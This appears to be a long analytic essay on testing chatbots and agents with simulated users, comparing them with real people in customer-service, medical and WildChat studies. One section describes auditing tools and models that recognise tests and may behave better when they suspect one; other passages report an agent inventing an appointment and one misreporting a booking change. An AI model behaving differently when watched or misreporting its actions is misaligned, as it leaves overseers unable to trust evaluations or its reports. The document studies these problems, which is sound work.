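$$P(\text{failure}) = P(\text{user plays it down}) \times P(\text{failure} \mid \text{user plays it down})$$

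If one in 50 users with an emergency plays it down, and the chatbot fails with seven in nine of those users, it would withdraw its advice in about 1.6% of emergencies. A tester whose simulated users matched this mix would need about 190 emergency conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. If every simulated user played down the symptom, two conversations would be enough. But that test doesn't measure how often real users play down emergencies, which has to be estimated from real conversations.

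*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models in 48,540 simulated conversations about matters such as health, learning and relationships. In the tests that looked for a harmful behaviour, the models avoided it 53.1% of the time. The prompts told the simulated users to keep pressing and to change tactics if the model deflected them, so this score, like others from pressure tests, shouldn't be read as the rate for ordinary conversations.

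Hard cases can be poor predictors of how often a model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast its rate of misbehaviour after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time. Forecasts from prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly got it right 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

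Replaying ordinary conversations has weaknesses too. Across all 20 types of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change. The forecast for one type, "calculator hacking", was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replayed setting and the real one, especially in how tools behaved. Still, representative conversations are the better starting point for estimating how often failures happen, and difficult ones for finding the worst that can happen.

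### How much a difficult user changes the result

Researchers have made simulated users difficult in several ways. *ChatChecker* (Mayr, Schimpf and Bohné, 2025) generates "challenging" personas that push a chatbot to its limits while still acting like people. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (Negi, Sorokin and colleagues, 2026) gives a simulated driver five strategies, each aimed at a particular failure. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues tested their simulated users with and without instructions to provoke a failure. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* simulates impatience, among other behaviors. The table shows how often each test found a failure.

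| Test | What counts as a failure | Ordinary user | Difficult user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayr and colleagues, tourist assistant | Dialogue with a breakdown | 68% | 92% |
| Mayr and colleagues, goal-setting assistant | Dialogue with a breakdown | 38% | 66% |
| Negi and colleagues, in-car assistant | Conversation below the pass mark | 19.2% | 82.7% |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, three models | Harmful behaviour, or helpful behaviour missing | 35.9% | 39.8% |
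| *Non-Collaborative User Simulators*, GPT-4.1-mini with impatient users | τ-bench task not completed | 54.5% | 54.9% |

The in-car result is so large partly because the strategies made the tasks harder. One strategy was to request a route with at least three stops and tight time windows. Poor planning appeared in 62.3% of the conversations with strategies and 0.6% of those without, but a polite, patient driver could make the same request. The program also tracked which failures had already occurred and then targeted others, so each conversation was bound to produce more types of failure.

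Conversations with strategies contained 2.96 times as many distinct types of failure as those without, but the strategies didn't uncover three times as many types overall. When Negi and colleagues grouped the failed conversations by similarity, those with ordinary simulated drivers fell into 99.0% of the groups and those with difficult drivers into 96.9%. Even poor planning turned up about 60 times with ordinary drivers, among 12,035 failures. The mix of failures changed less than the failure rate did. Based on the published shares, the total variation distance between the two mixes was at least 0.17. The strategies mostly made known kinds of failure much easier to find, which is valuable if each conversation takes a lot of time or money to run or read.

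In ImpactBench, by contrast, even the ordinary users were trying to bring out failures, because a language model had written every scenario to test for a particular behaviour. The extra instructions therefore had less to add. The failure rate rose by 3.9 percentage points, but the comparison covered only 48 scenarios, so the 95% interval is wide, from −3.7 to 12.0. The instructions may have had no effect or may have raised the failure rate by a third.

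A difficult user can also find more failures by talking for longer. With the goal-setting assistant, Mayr and colleagues found 4.2 breakdowns per ten dialogues with ordinary personas and 30.8 with challenging ones. Length explains only a small part of this increase, because the dialogues were 43% longer but breakdowns per chatbot turn rose about fivefold. With the tourist assistant, total breakdowns rose from 22.6 to 25.2, but breakdowns per turn fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.23. This increase seems to come mainly from longer dialogues, although the challenging users also crashed the assistant more often. The exact counts are uncertain because a language model identified the breakdowns, and it had misjudged about a third of the turns in a set of English dialogues.

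### Impatience in tone and in substance

He, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents*, report much larger effects of impatience than those in the last row of the table. They make the simulated user impatient by changing a language model's internal activity rather than by prompting it. They compare the model's activity on four pairs of replies that differ mainly in how impatient they are, average the differences, and add a multiple of that average to its activity while it plays the user. With impatient users in τ-bench's retail tasks, success fell by 2.6% for GLM-4.5, 25.9% for GPT-4o, 31.2% for Kimi K2 and 62.6% for GPT-5.

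The difference may arise because traits set by a prompt fade, and a simulated user that is impatient only in its opening message won't test an agent very hard. In a separate comparison by He and colleagues, people judged that the intended trait had faded by the end of 94.3% of conversations in which a prompt had set it. With the modified model, they judged that the trait had strengthened in 52.4% of conversations.

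The other reason, probably more important, is that the studies differ in whether the user still provides the facts. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators* tracks every piece of information the agent needs and doesn't let the user end the conversation before giving it, so its impatient users are rude but still provide everything. The difficult users in He and colleagues' study often withhold information until the agent insists. The two studies also used different agents, so we can't tell from them how much each reason contributes.

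Other tests suggest that a user's tone matters less than the information they give. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a customer-service benchmark, reports a success rate of 58.3% on 20 tasks with calm, patient and clear users. Making the users angry lowered it to 55.0%, making them impatient to 48.1%, and making them vague to 45.0%. With users who had all three traits, it fell to 40.0%. The researchers chose these tasks because personas strongly affected them, so the effects would be smaller on typical tasks. *Food4All* (2025), which tests agents that direct people to food aid, found that contradictory information did more damage than impatience or unreasonable demands, because the agent searched before resolving the contradiction.

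Tone can still cause problems indirectly. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators*, all five agents apologised far more to impatient users, which used up some of the 30 steps allowed for each task. Users who went off topic were even more difficult, lowering success by an average of 29.1% relative to cooperative users. Some agents focused so much on the small talk that they never made the booking.

### A real weakness or an impossible user

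He and colleagues print a conversation in which both the agent and the simulated customer are at fault. The customer wants to downgrade all business-class flights to economy. The instruction describes the customer as angry but willing to cooperate, yet the modified user model objects to giving its details. The agent eventually reports that it has moved one booking to economy, but its tool call still has "business" as the cabin. This error would have affected a calm customer too. The customer then ends the conversation although the agent's final message covers only one of the five bookings, so the task would have failed even with a correct tool call.

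The clerk test, which helps assign blame for failures with people, also helps tell a weak agent from an impossible user. A clerk could have succeeded in a case from *HoosierHelp* (2026), a benchmark for finding social services. The user needed housing help in Brazil, Indiana, and told the agent to hurry up. The agent could have searched with the information it had, but it invented a county and a Monday noon appointment and recommended the wrong service. By contrast, Mayr and colleagues found that their simulated tourists kept asking about hotel room amenities, which the assistant had no data on. They told the simulator about this gap so these questions wouldn't dominate the results. A different test could reasonably keep the questions and check whether the assistant says it doesn't know.

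The clerk test is unnecessary when success doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. An agent can't exchange a lamp for a customer who won't identify the order, but a triage chatbot can keep telling a bleeding patient to go to hospital whatever she replies, even if she is unusually persistent.

A tester who tries many difficult users will also find some apparent weaknesses by chance. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time, and 20 personas with no effect on it each get 60 conversations. On average, the agent's success rate with the worst-looking persona will be about 12 points below its true rate. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, therefore search for weak spots on one set of tasks and check them on another. In one of their τ-bench studies, an agent with added planning and checking steps beat a simpler one by 3.75 points on the first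 40 tasks, a difference of three conversations in 80, but had no advantage on the other 40 tasks.

Fixes need to be tested on new scenarios for the same reason. After its developers fixed it, the Kenyan chatbot held its position in every scenario, but those scenarios seem to include the ones that guided the fixes. Even with new scenarios, nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%.

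### Models that notice the test

Safety researchers also use models as difficult users. In Petri, an automated auditing tool, one model plays the user, often simulates the surrounding computer systems as well, and tries to get another model to misbehave. The auditor can try many approaches that a person would find tedious, but its success can depend on the background material it receives, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026).

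The tested model may realise that its user is not real. In Petri simulations described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), most models considered whether the internet services they reached were simulated in more than half of their runs. Williams and colleagues found that replayed ChatGPT conversations made models suspicious about as rarely as real use did, while models recognised traditional tests much more often. A user who tries six tactics in a row to get the same forbidden answer may also lead the model to suspect a test.

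A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it would in real use. It might behave well to pass a safety test, or take a risk on a website it thinks is fake that it would avoid on a real one. To illustrate the first case, suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of conversations when it suspects nothing and 2% when it suspects a test. If it is suspicious in 60% of audits and 5% of real conversations, it will misbehave in 5.2% of audits and 9.6% of real conversations. Recognition rates alone don't show whether audits overstate or understate misbehaviour, so a researcher would have to measure the effect by giving the model the same situation with and without the clues that suggest a test.

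Starting from real sessions should leave fewer clues that the model is being tested. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) has the auditor take over in the middle of a real session. A judge then compares the result with other real sessions to check whether the auditor's part is less convincing than the original. The method also scans each transcript for signs that the model suspects a test, but the scan can only catch suspicions that appear in the text.

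### Harms that build up over weeks

Ten turns are enough to find a chatbot that gives in to a worried patient, but some harms take much longer to appear. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that several widely reported cases of harm developed over many interactions, and that some behaviour becomes worrying only when repeated. Choosing a course once for an undecided student may be helpful, but making every decision for that student for two months may leave the student less able to decide alone. ImpactBench's conversations last at most six turns, so its judge can catch the model taking over one decision but not the habit that forms with repetition.

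The risk of harm in a conversation may depend on what has happened before, for example because a chatbot's agreement makes a user more certain of a false belief. Short tests could then underestimate long-term harm, which they could predict if the risk were constant. If the chance of harm were 0.1% in each of a user's first 40 conversations and 5% in each of the next 20, about 66% of users would be harmed at least once. A tester who simulated only first conversations and assumed a constant risk would predict 6%.

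Longer simulations would help with part of this. *SIM-UT* cites earlier work on mental health chatbots in which risks often emerged gradually over a simulated conversation. But to cover weeks of use, a simulated user would have to keep coming back, and the chatbot would have to remember it. Testers usually prevent this. The Kenyan developers stopped the chatbot's memory from carrying over between scenarios because they could not interpret the scores otherwise. That was the right choice for comparing scenarios, but it removed any effect that builds up between visits.

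Replaying real conversations is another way to test their late stages. Williams and colleagues sampled users' messages at random, so some come from late in long conversations, and the new model has to respond to everything that came before. But an older model wrote the earlier replies, and the test stops after one new reply. It can show whether the new model reinforces an established false belief, but not whether it would have let the belief develop.

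Simulated conversations, however many are run, can only show what the chatbot does, because a simulated user has no sleep, friendships or job to lose. If a simulated user becomes dependent or deluded, that reflects its prompt and training, and a person might respond differently. Measuring harm to users requires records from people who used a chatbot for weeks and information about how they were doing before and after. It also requires a comparison with similar people who used it less, since someone whose life is already going badly may turn to a chatbot more often.

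## How much users reveal and how they react to mistakes

Most tests use much easier users than these. An ordinary simulated user cooperates in three ways, each of which hides a different failure. It gives information early, so an agent that forgets to ask for missing facts gets them anyway. It states its request clearly, so an agent that misreads vague requests rarely receives one. It also helps the agent recover from mistakes, so the test doesn't show how the agent handles an annoyed user. People can cooperate in one of these ways without the others. A customer may give the order number at the start and lose their temper two messages later, or stay polite but never make clear which lamp they mean.

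### One return in two styles

Zhou and colleagues had paid participants play the customers in τ-bench. Their paper includes two versions of a request to return an air purifier. In one, GPT-4o plays the customer. It gives its name and postcode in full sentences and adds that it doesn't remember the order number, and the agent finds the order immediately. The customer then confirms the item, the order number and a refund through PayPal in one message. The return takes three turns.

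The participant needs eight. They type the name and postcode without a full sentence, the login fails, and the agent asks again. They then send what looks like a user name. When the agent asks which order they mean, they write "I am not sure".

The table shows what would happen if the agent had certain faults, which are invented.

| Fault in the agent | Simulated customer's style | Participant's style |
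|---|---|---|
| It never asks where the refund should go and always uses a gift card | The customer mentions PayPal, so the agent corrects the refund | The customer answers only what the agent asks, so the refund is wrong |
| It can read a name and postcode only in a full sentence | The lookup works | The lookup fails |
| After a failed lookup, it repeats its question word for word | The customer offers an email address instead | The customer doesn't know what else to try, and the conversation stalls |

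With the simulated customer, an agent with all three faults could score the same as an agent with none. The real login failure is weaker evidence, because both customers gave the same name and postcode and the agent may simply have made a mistake the second time.

### The same tasks with people and 31 simulated users

The full study compared 451 participants with 31 language models on 165 τ-bench tasks from the retail and airline domains. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout, and three participants attempted each task. Four of the models were specially trained to imitate users or sound human, and the rest were general-purpose models with a prompt.

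The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, but less often with the four specialised models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to those models' trouble following complicated instructions, not to realism.

GPT-4o wrote very differently from people:

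| Share of user turns | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Polite wording | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Uncertain wording | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Change of approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

A change of approach is a message that gives a stuck agent another way forward, such as "let me try giving you my email instead". Simulated users' higher rate of uncertain wording can be consistent with clear requests, since a customer who writes that they think they might want to return an item has still told the agent what to do. In one exchange, GPT-4o, as the simulated user, wrote about possibly being cursed with bad luck and then supplied another email address. Seshadri and colleagues found a similar difference in questions, which appeared in 18.8% of simulated users' turns and 9.8% of people's.

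Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users put agents in "easy mode" and so inflate their success. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the simulated users' habits one at a time, so it can't show how much of the 14-point gap comes from early disclosure, clear wording or help after mistakes.

### The User-Sim Index and what it leaves out

To summarise how closely a simulated user resembles people, Zhou and colleagues combine six scores into a User-Sim Index:

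$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + \mathrm{Eval}\right)$$

The first four scores cover communication style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. ECE is the calibration error for success rates, and Eval measures how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's. Each behaviour within the first four scores gets

$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

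where $M$ is the simulated rate and $H$ the human rate. GPT-4o's short turns therefore score 6.7 out of 100, and its changes of approach score 61. People score 92.7 on the whole index when compared with other people, and the best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0.

The formula gives rare behaviours a lot of weight. If people show emotion in 1% of turns and a simulated user in 0.5%, the score is 67, the same as for rates of 80% and 40%. The score also doesn't show the direction of an error. A simulated user twice as polite as people scores the same as one half as polite, though the two errors could have opposite effects on an agent.

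Most of the behavioural scores come from matching words and patterns, which can produce both false positives and false negatives. Zhou and colleagues list "instead" as a sign of a changed approach, but one participant used it to ask for the same luggage set in red, which was the original request. In their airline example of reactions to errors, the participant twice wrote "Wrong reservation", which sounds irritated but contains none of the words they list as examples of emotion or accusation. The participant had also supplied the first wrong reservation number, so the example doesn't begin with a mistake by the agent. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they count these words in all turns, not only those that follow an agent's error.

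Short messages have little room for the listed words. But even if none of people's short turns contained a change of approach, the rate in their longer turns would be about 12%, well below GPT-4o's 19%.

Early disclosure is also hard to measure this way. One score is the share of a user's words that fall in the first two turns. If all turns are equally long, this share is 50% for a user who needs four turns and 25% for one who needs eight, so it partly measures how quickly the agent finishes.

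Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the behavioural part of the index on sessions in which users and agents built things such as apps. They moved simulated users' requirements into the opening messages and checked whether the index gave these users lower scores. Groups of unmodified users scored higher than groups of modified ones in about 61% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The researchers' own method, which compares the kinds of action users took, was right 96% of the time. The index was designed for a different setting, but its result here is too weak for a developer to rely on it to detect early disclosure.

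A high index also doesn't mean that the agent's success rates are realistic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest calibration error of all 31 models (0.081, equal to the average difference between groups of people) but one of the lowest indexes, 60.3. Calibration makes up a sixth of the index and varied little among most models, so differences in style and reactions largely determine the ranking.

The human data also has limits. Participants were role-playing, all lived in the United States, and could see some of the agent's intermediate steps, such as searches, which a shop would normally hide. The language model that checked their effort rejected 6 of 40 conversations that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tended to reject the vaguest or most careless conversations, the remaining participants were easier to serve than people in general.

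### A prompt that asks for less cooperation

Zhou and colleagues tried to make a simulated user, played by GPT-5-mini, less cooperative by changing its prompt. On 50 tasks, they told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask questions, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Original prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns | 11% | 44% | 28% |
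| Words in the first two turns | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Uncertain turns | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Turns with a dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Turns with emotion words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Turns with a change of approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The index fell by 6.3 points, although politeness and early disclosure moved towards the human rates. More than half of the fall came from the score for reactions to errors, which dropped from 73.6 to 50.1. About ten of those 23.5 points came from the change in emotion words, from 1.3% to 0.7% of turns. If the 50 conversations had eight user turns each, that change amounts to two or three messages.

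The lower index is therefore weak evidence that the new prompt made the simulated user worse for testing. The rise in calibration error from 0.18 to 0.29 is more concerning, although with 50 tasks spread over five difficulty levels, chance could have a large effect on these figures. GPT-5-mini also changed its approach less often than people did, whichever prompt it was given, while GPT-4o did so more often, so a correction that suits one model may make another less realistic.

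### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

After each conversation, participants rated the agent. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and scored the agent's quality much higher. On a three-point scale for how human the agent seemed, its ratings were on average 1.11 points higher than participants' ratings, or 55% of the scale's range, so a developer who used them could easily miss that customers find the agent robotic. Its overall ratings were higher by 18% of the range, but it rated task completion slightly lower than participants did.

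People also often disagreed with τ-bench's scoring program. They judged 70.6% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successes, and 33% of those it scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. The second figure may include correct refusals, because participants could answer that policy had ruled out the request. The program gave full marks to 81% of the conversations in which they chose that answer.

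These disagreements complicate the claim that simulated users inflate success. The program marked 36.4% of the conversations with people as failures, so about 26% of all conversations with people were marked as failures but considered successful by the participant. That is nearly twice the 14-point gap between people and the most favourable simulated user.

In some of these conversations, the participant may have misread the instructions and been happy with what the agent did, as a real customer with no script would have been. In others, the agent may have made a mistake that the participant didn't notice. Zhou and colleagues don't separate these cases, and participants didn't judge the simulated conversations, so nobody knows how large the gap would be if people judged both sets.

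The results therefore support only the narrower claim that the agent reaches the expected final database more often with most general-purpose simulated users than with people. These success rates don't measure how much a simulated test overstates the quality of service to customers.

### How fast users reveal a request

In customer service, the person and the simulated user can start from the same instructions. Ordinary chatbot users have no instructions, so researchers must reconstruct what those users wanted. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, did this for WildChat conversations by splitting each request into separate pieces of information and recording when the user first gave each one.

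In conversations of up to six turns, real users revealed 56% of the request in their first message. GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted to play users, revealed 70% to 77%, so less of the request was missing when the chatbot first replied. Real users also used fewer words, with a median of 34 per piece of information, compared with 77 to 190 for the six prompted models.

Some of the difference in timing comes from hindsight. The researchers derived each request from the finished conversation and gave a version of it to the simulated user at the start. A person who reads a poem and then decides it should rhyme couldn't have asked for that in the first message. An agent that fails to ask about rhyme at the start makes a smaller mistake than one that fails to ask which order to refund.

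Gul and colleagues also trained a simulated user, UserLM-2.0, to reveal requests more naturally. They first trained a model on real users' messages, then rewarded it for covering the whole request, ending at the right time and fooling a second model trained to distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. Rewarding coverage can lead a simulated user to put everything in its first message. To discourage it from simply paraphrasing the request, the researchers gave it only a summary and checked its messages against the full version. They also retrained the second model every 25 steps, because the simulated user soon learned a narrow trick for fooling a fixed one.

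UserLM-2.0 came closest to real users in how it spread information over the conversation, and it repeated itself about as often as they did. Gul and colleagues counted 46.2% of its conversations as valid, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users. A valid conversation had to cover at least 80% of the request, end properly, avoid basic errors such as switching roles, and be classified as real by at least one of three detectors. The last condition is lenient, since a detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave its conversations an average probability of only 9% of being real. The share of valid conversations fell to 12.6% for requests with seven pieces of information. The model also learned only from chat, without tools or a database, so it isn't ready to replace the customer in a test like τ-bench.

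### Typos are easier to copy than brevity

Liu and colleagues told most of their simulated users that people make typos, are lazy about typing and split information across turns. GPT-5.2, playing "a human user", almost matched real users' rate of writing errors (9.9 compared with 9.2). But it wrote an average of 659 words per conversation, compared with 150 for real users, and used fewer turns, so it wrote about 131 words per turn instead of 21. A chatbot can still easily handle a message with spelling mistakes if the message contains every fact it needs.

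The simulated users also asked for different things. Real users mostly looked up facts or had the chatbot write something, while simulated users more often wanted advice on how to do a task or an analysis. When applying for jobs, for example, real users asked for a CV, while users simulated by GPT-4o-mini asked how to improve one. A chatbot that invents previous employers when it writes a CV might do well in a test where users only want advice. The total variation distance between real and simulated requests was 0.28 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.15 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's distance for feedback was higher, at 0.28, so more realistic requests didn't guarantee equally realistic reactions.

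Simulated users often mentioned relationships, past events and plans, which they had to make up because their instructions left out personal details. Giving GPT-5.2 a persona suited to the task made this worse, increasing the distance between its disclosures and those of real users from 0.58 to 0.92. Simulated users could talk more about themselves and still leave out necessary facts. In one medical conversation, the real user supplied a patient's blood pressure, temperature and other findings. The simulated user, whose instructions included only the goal of getting a diagnosis, described a different patient in much less detail. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) likewise found that 24 simulators for coding and writing tasks missed some real behaviours and invented others.

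A tester who mainly wants to know whether an agent asks for missing facts can have the simulated user withhold them. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, the simulated user answers only what the agent asks. One user wants to pay a friend back for a concert ticket, and the agent has to find out which friend and how much. Withholding facts exposes agents that guess, but it also makes the simulated users more secretive than most people, who would probably name the friend unprompted.

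The agent also has to ask the right questions. In an example from *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, a student can't find the launch button for a practice test. The agent keeps suggesting browser fixes after the student has ruled them out, when it should have asked about the account or the order. If the student had mentioned an incomplete order in the first message, the conversation would not have revealed this failure.

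### Correction, debugging and annoyance

Simulated users can be polite and still disagree with the agent. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* looked at WildChat conversations in which the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. Of the real users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. GPT-6 Luna, playing the same users, pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. Three of the four other models tested also pushed back more than real users overall.

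Luna's reaction depended mostly on whether the chatbot was right. When a language model judged the chatbot's challenge to be wrong, Luna disputed it 48.8% of the time and real users 23.8%. When the model judged the challenge to be correct, Luna and real users disputed it at similar rates (21.1% and 19.3%). Luna even corrected beliefs that it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the chatbot agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but Luna, replying in the user's place, explained what was wrong with it.

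The judge came from the same family of models as Luna, so its "wrong" labels may partly reflect that family's views, though labels from a Claude model showed a similar pattern. If the pattern holds in other settings, a chatbot that makes a false claim will get a useful correction about twice as often in a simulated test as in real use, so its ability to recover will look better than it is.

Simulated users can also do part of the agent's work. In one session from Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, a real user wanted an app that draws an aiming mark over a video game. They complained that its colour wasn't updating and left the agent to find out why. GPT-5.6 Terra, simulating this user, told the agent that the code was calling a property as if it were a function and that it should fix those calls first. Across all sessions, Terra's messages contained code 3.46 times as often as real users' messages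 did. An agent that can't find its own bugs could pass a test with such a simulated user and then fail with people who can only describe what they see.

Annoyance is harder to study with paid participants, who lose nothing when a role-played refund goes wrong. In the 50-task trial, emotion words appeared in only 1.3% of people's turns, the same as for GPT-5-mini with its original prompt, but this match doesn't show that the simulated user expressed annoyance realistically. The randomised shopping experiment by Meshi and colleagues, in which poor service made people more frustrated, is better evidence.

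Simulated users are a better test of how an agent handles annoyance when their mood depends on what the agent does. *Controllable User Simulation* ran 500 conversations with each of several agents. Users scripted to end up frustrated did so in about 75% to 78% of conversations, whichever agent they met. This is roughly six times the human rate, and it hides any difference between the agents. When the simulated users instead had little patience but no scripted outcome, 38.6% became frustrated with a dry, wordy agent and only 9.8% with a sympathetic one.

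## Failures the user does not notice

Users can only get annoyed at mistakes they notice. If someone asks a chatbot whether a painkiller is safe with their other tablets and thanks it for a wrong answer, their messages are the same as if the answer had been right.

These failures depend on what the user believes. A user may accept a wrong answer because they can't tell it's wrong. They may leave out a fact, such as a long car journey before their calf began to hurt, because they don't know it matters. They may also misread correct advice, taking "see a doctor if it gets worse" to mean that nothing is wrong. A better-informed user would avoid many of these failures, and a simulated user is usually better informed. It has the full task description, including the facts the tester considers decisive, and everything the underlying model learned in training.

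### Silence in 100,000 conversations

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled each conversation. A failure is visible if the user noticed it and reacted, for example by correcting the chatbot or repeating the request, and invisible if the user did not notice or did not react. Claude found failures in 62,557 conversations, of which 12% had only visible failures, 79% had only invisible ones and 9% had both.

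Potts and Sudhof describe eight recurring patterns, several of which can occur in one conversation. In the most common, the "walkaway", the user stops writing although the problem is unsolved. In a "silent mismatch", the chatbot gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and in a "confidence trap", the user accepts a confident wrong answer. Less often, the conversation drifts off the subject, repeats itself without progress or recovers only partly from an error, or the chatbot contradicts itself. The eighth is a catch-all that covers only ten conversations.

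The 79% largely reflects how many users send one message and leave. These users may have noticed the failure, so the figure does not measure how many failures users missed. In the sample, 63% of users sent only one message and so never reacted to a response. In conversations with more than one user message, 50% of failures were invisible. If every failure in a one-message conversation counts as invisible, the overall 79% implies that 42% of failures came from longer conversations, which is close to those conversations' 37% share of the sample.

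Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the one-message requests to four newer models. Failures fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining ones were again invisible. This check has the same weakness, because the original users never saw the new replies and so couldn't have reacted to them.

Potts and Sudhof also measured reliability by comparing models with each other, not with people, although they read transcripts themselves to develop the categories. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both labelled 10,000 conversations. When they worked directly from the transcripts, they agreed on 86% of labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). Potts and Sudhof then had three models tag each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error or a frustrated user, and showed the two labelling models only a summary of the tags. Agreement rose to 94%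 and kappa to 0.84, but this mainly shows that the two models draw the same conclusions from the same summary. For the tag that marks a factual error, kappa was only 0.49.

More skilled users seem to react to a larger share of failures. In *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had a model rate users' skill with AI in about 21,000 WildChat conversations. Failures occurred in 24% of the least skilled users' conversations and 64% of the most skilled users', who attempted harder tasks. However, 85.6% of the least skilled users' failures were invisible, compared with 22.1% of the most skilled users'. That makes about 21 invisible failures per 100 conversations for the least skilled and 14 for the most skilled. The comparison is partly circular, because users were rated as more skilled for checking and refining the chatbot's answers, so complaining about a failure also makes a user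 look skilled. Still, a simulated user that questions every doubtful reply resembles the most skilled users, who are rare in WildChat.

### What people took from a medical chatbot

To find out whether a silent user was misled, researchers have to ask what the user concluded. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

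The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally used at home (mostly search engines and trusted health websites). They also gave the scenarios directly to the three models and later repeated the study with simulated participants.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
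|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |

People who used the models chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost at two stages. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, about 26 percentage points less often than when they saw the whole scenario. Participants then named a relevant condition in their final answers at least 34 percentage points less often than the chatbots had mentioned one.

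To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. With such a small sample, the true share of conversations like these nine could plausibly be from 15% to 49%. The chatbots also made mistakes. Two participants described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

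The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". The chatbot had mixed the right answer with wrong ones, so people misreading good advice doesn't fully explain the loss. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical triage, notes that ambiguous advice can lead people to seek too little care or too much, and cites a national survey in which 36% of American adults had basic or lower health literacy.

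Participants could reread the scenario at any time, so when they left out facts, they had either overlooked them or thought them unimportant. Real patients know their own history, but nobody has written down the relevant parts for them, and they may be frightened or in pain. They could leave out more or less than the participants did. The study also used models from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions.

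### The simulated participants

GPT-4o played every simulated participant. Bean and colleagues gave it the scenario, told it that the patient had no medical knowledge and instructed it to use everyday language. They ran each scenario ten times with each of the three chatbots, for 300 conversations in total.

The simulated participants chose the right level of care about as often as the models did alone (57.3% and 56.3%). For this question, the simulated test mostly measured what the models knew and missed the losses that occurred with people. The simulated participants did lose information about conditions, but much less than people did.

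Simulated participants' choices also varied far less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten runs chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one. Bean and colleagues found no relationship between the scenarios in which simulated participants named relevant conditions and those in which people did.

They call the simulated results for the level of care weakly predictive, with a regression slope of 0.33 for GPT-4o. This may understate how useful the results are. Nearly all the simulated scores were 0% or 100%, so a slope of 0.33 means that people did about 33 percentage points better on scenarios where simulated participants always succeeded than on those where they always failed. That difference would help a developer decide which scenarios to worry about, though with only ten scenarios it could be as small as 8 points or as large as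 58.

It is unclear how much the simulated participants relied on the chatbots. GPT-4o chooses the right level of care 64.7% of the time on its own, so a simulated participant could have answered from its own knowledge. Running the simulated participants without a chatbot would have shown how much they needed one.

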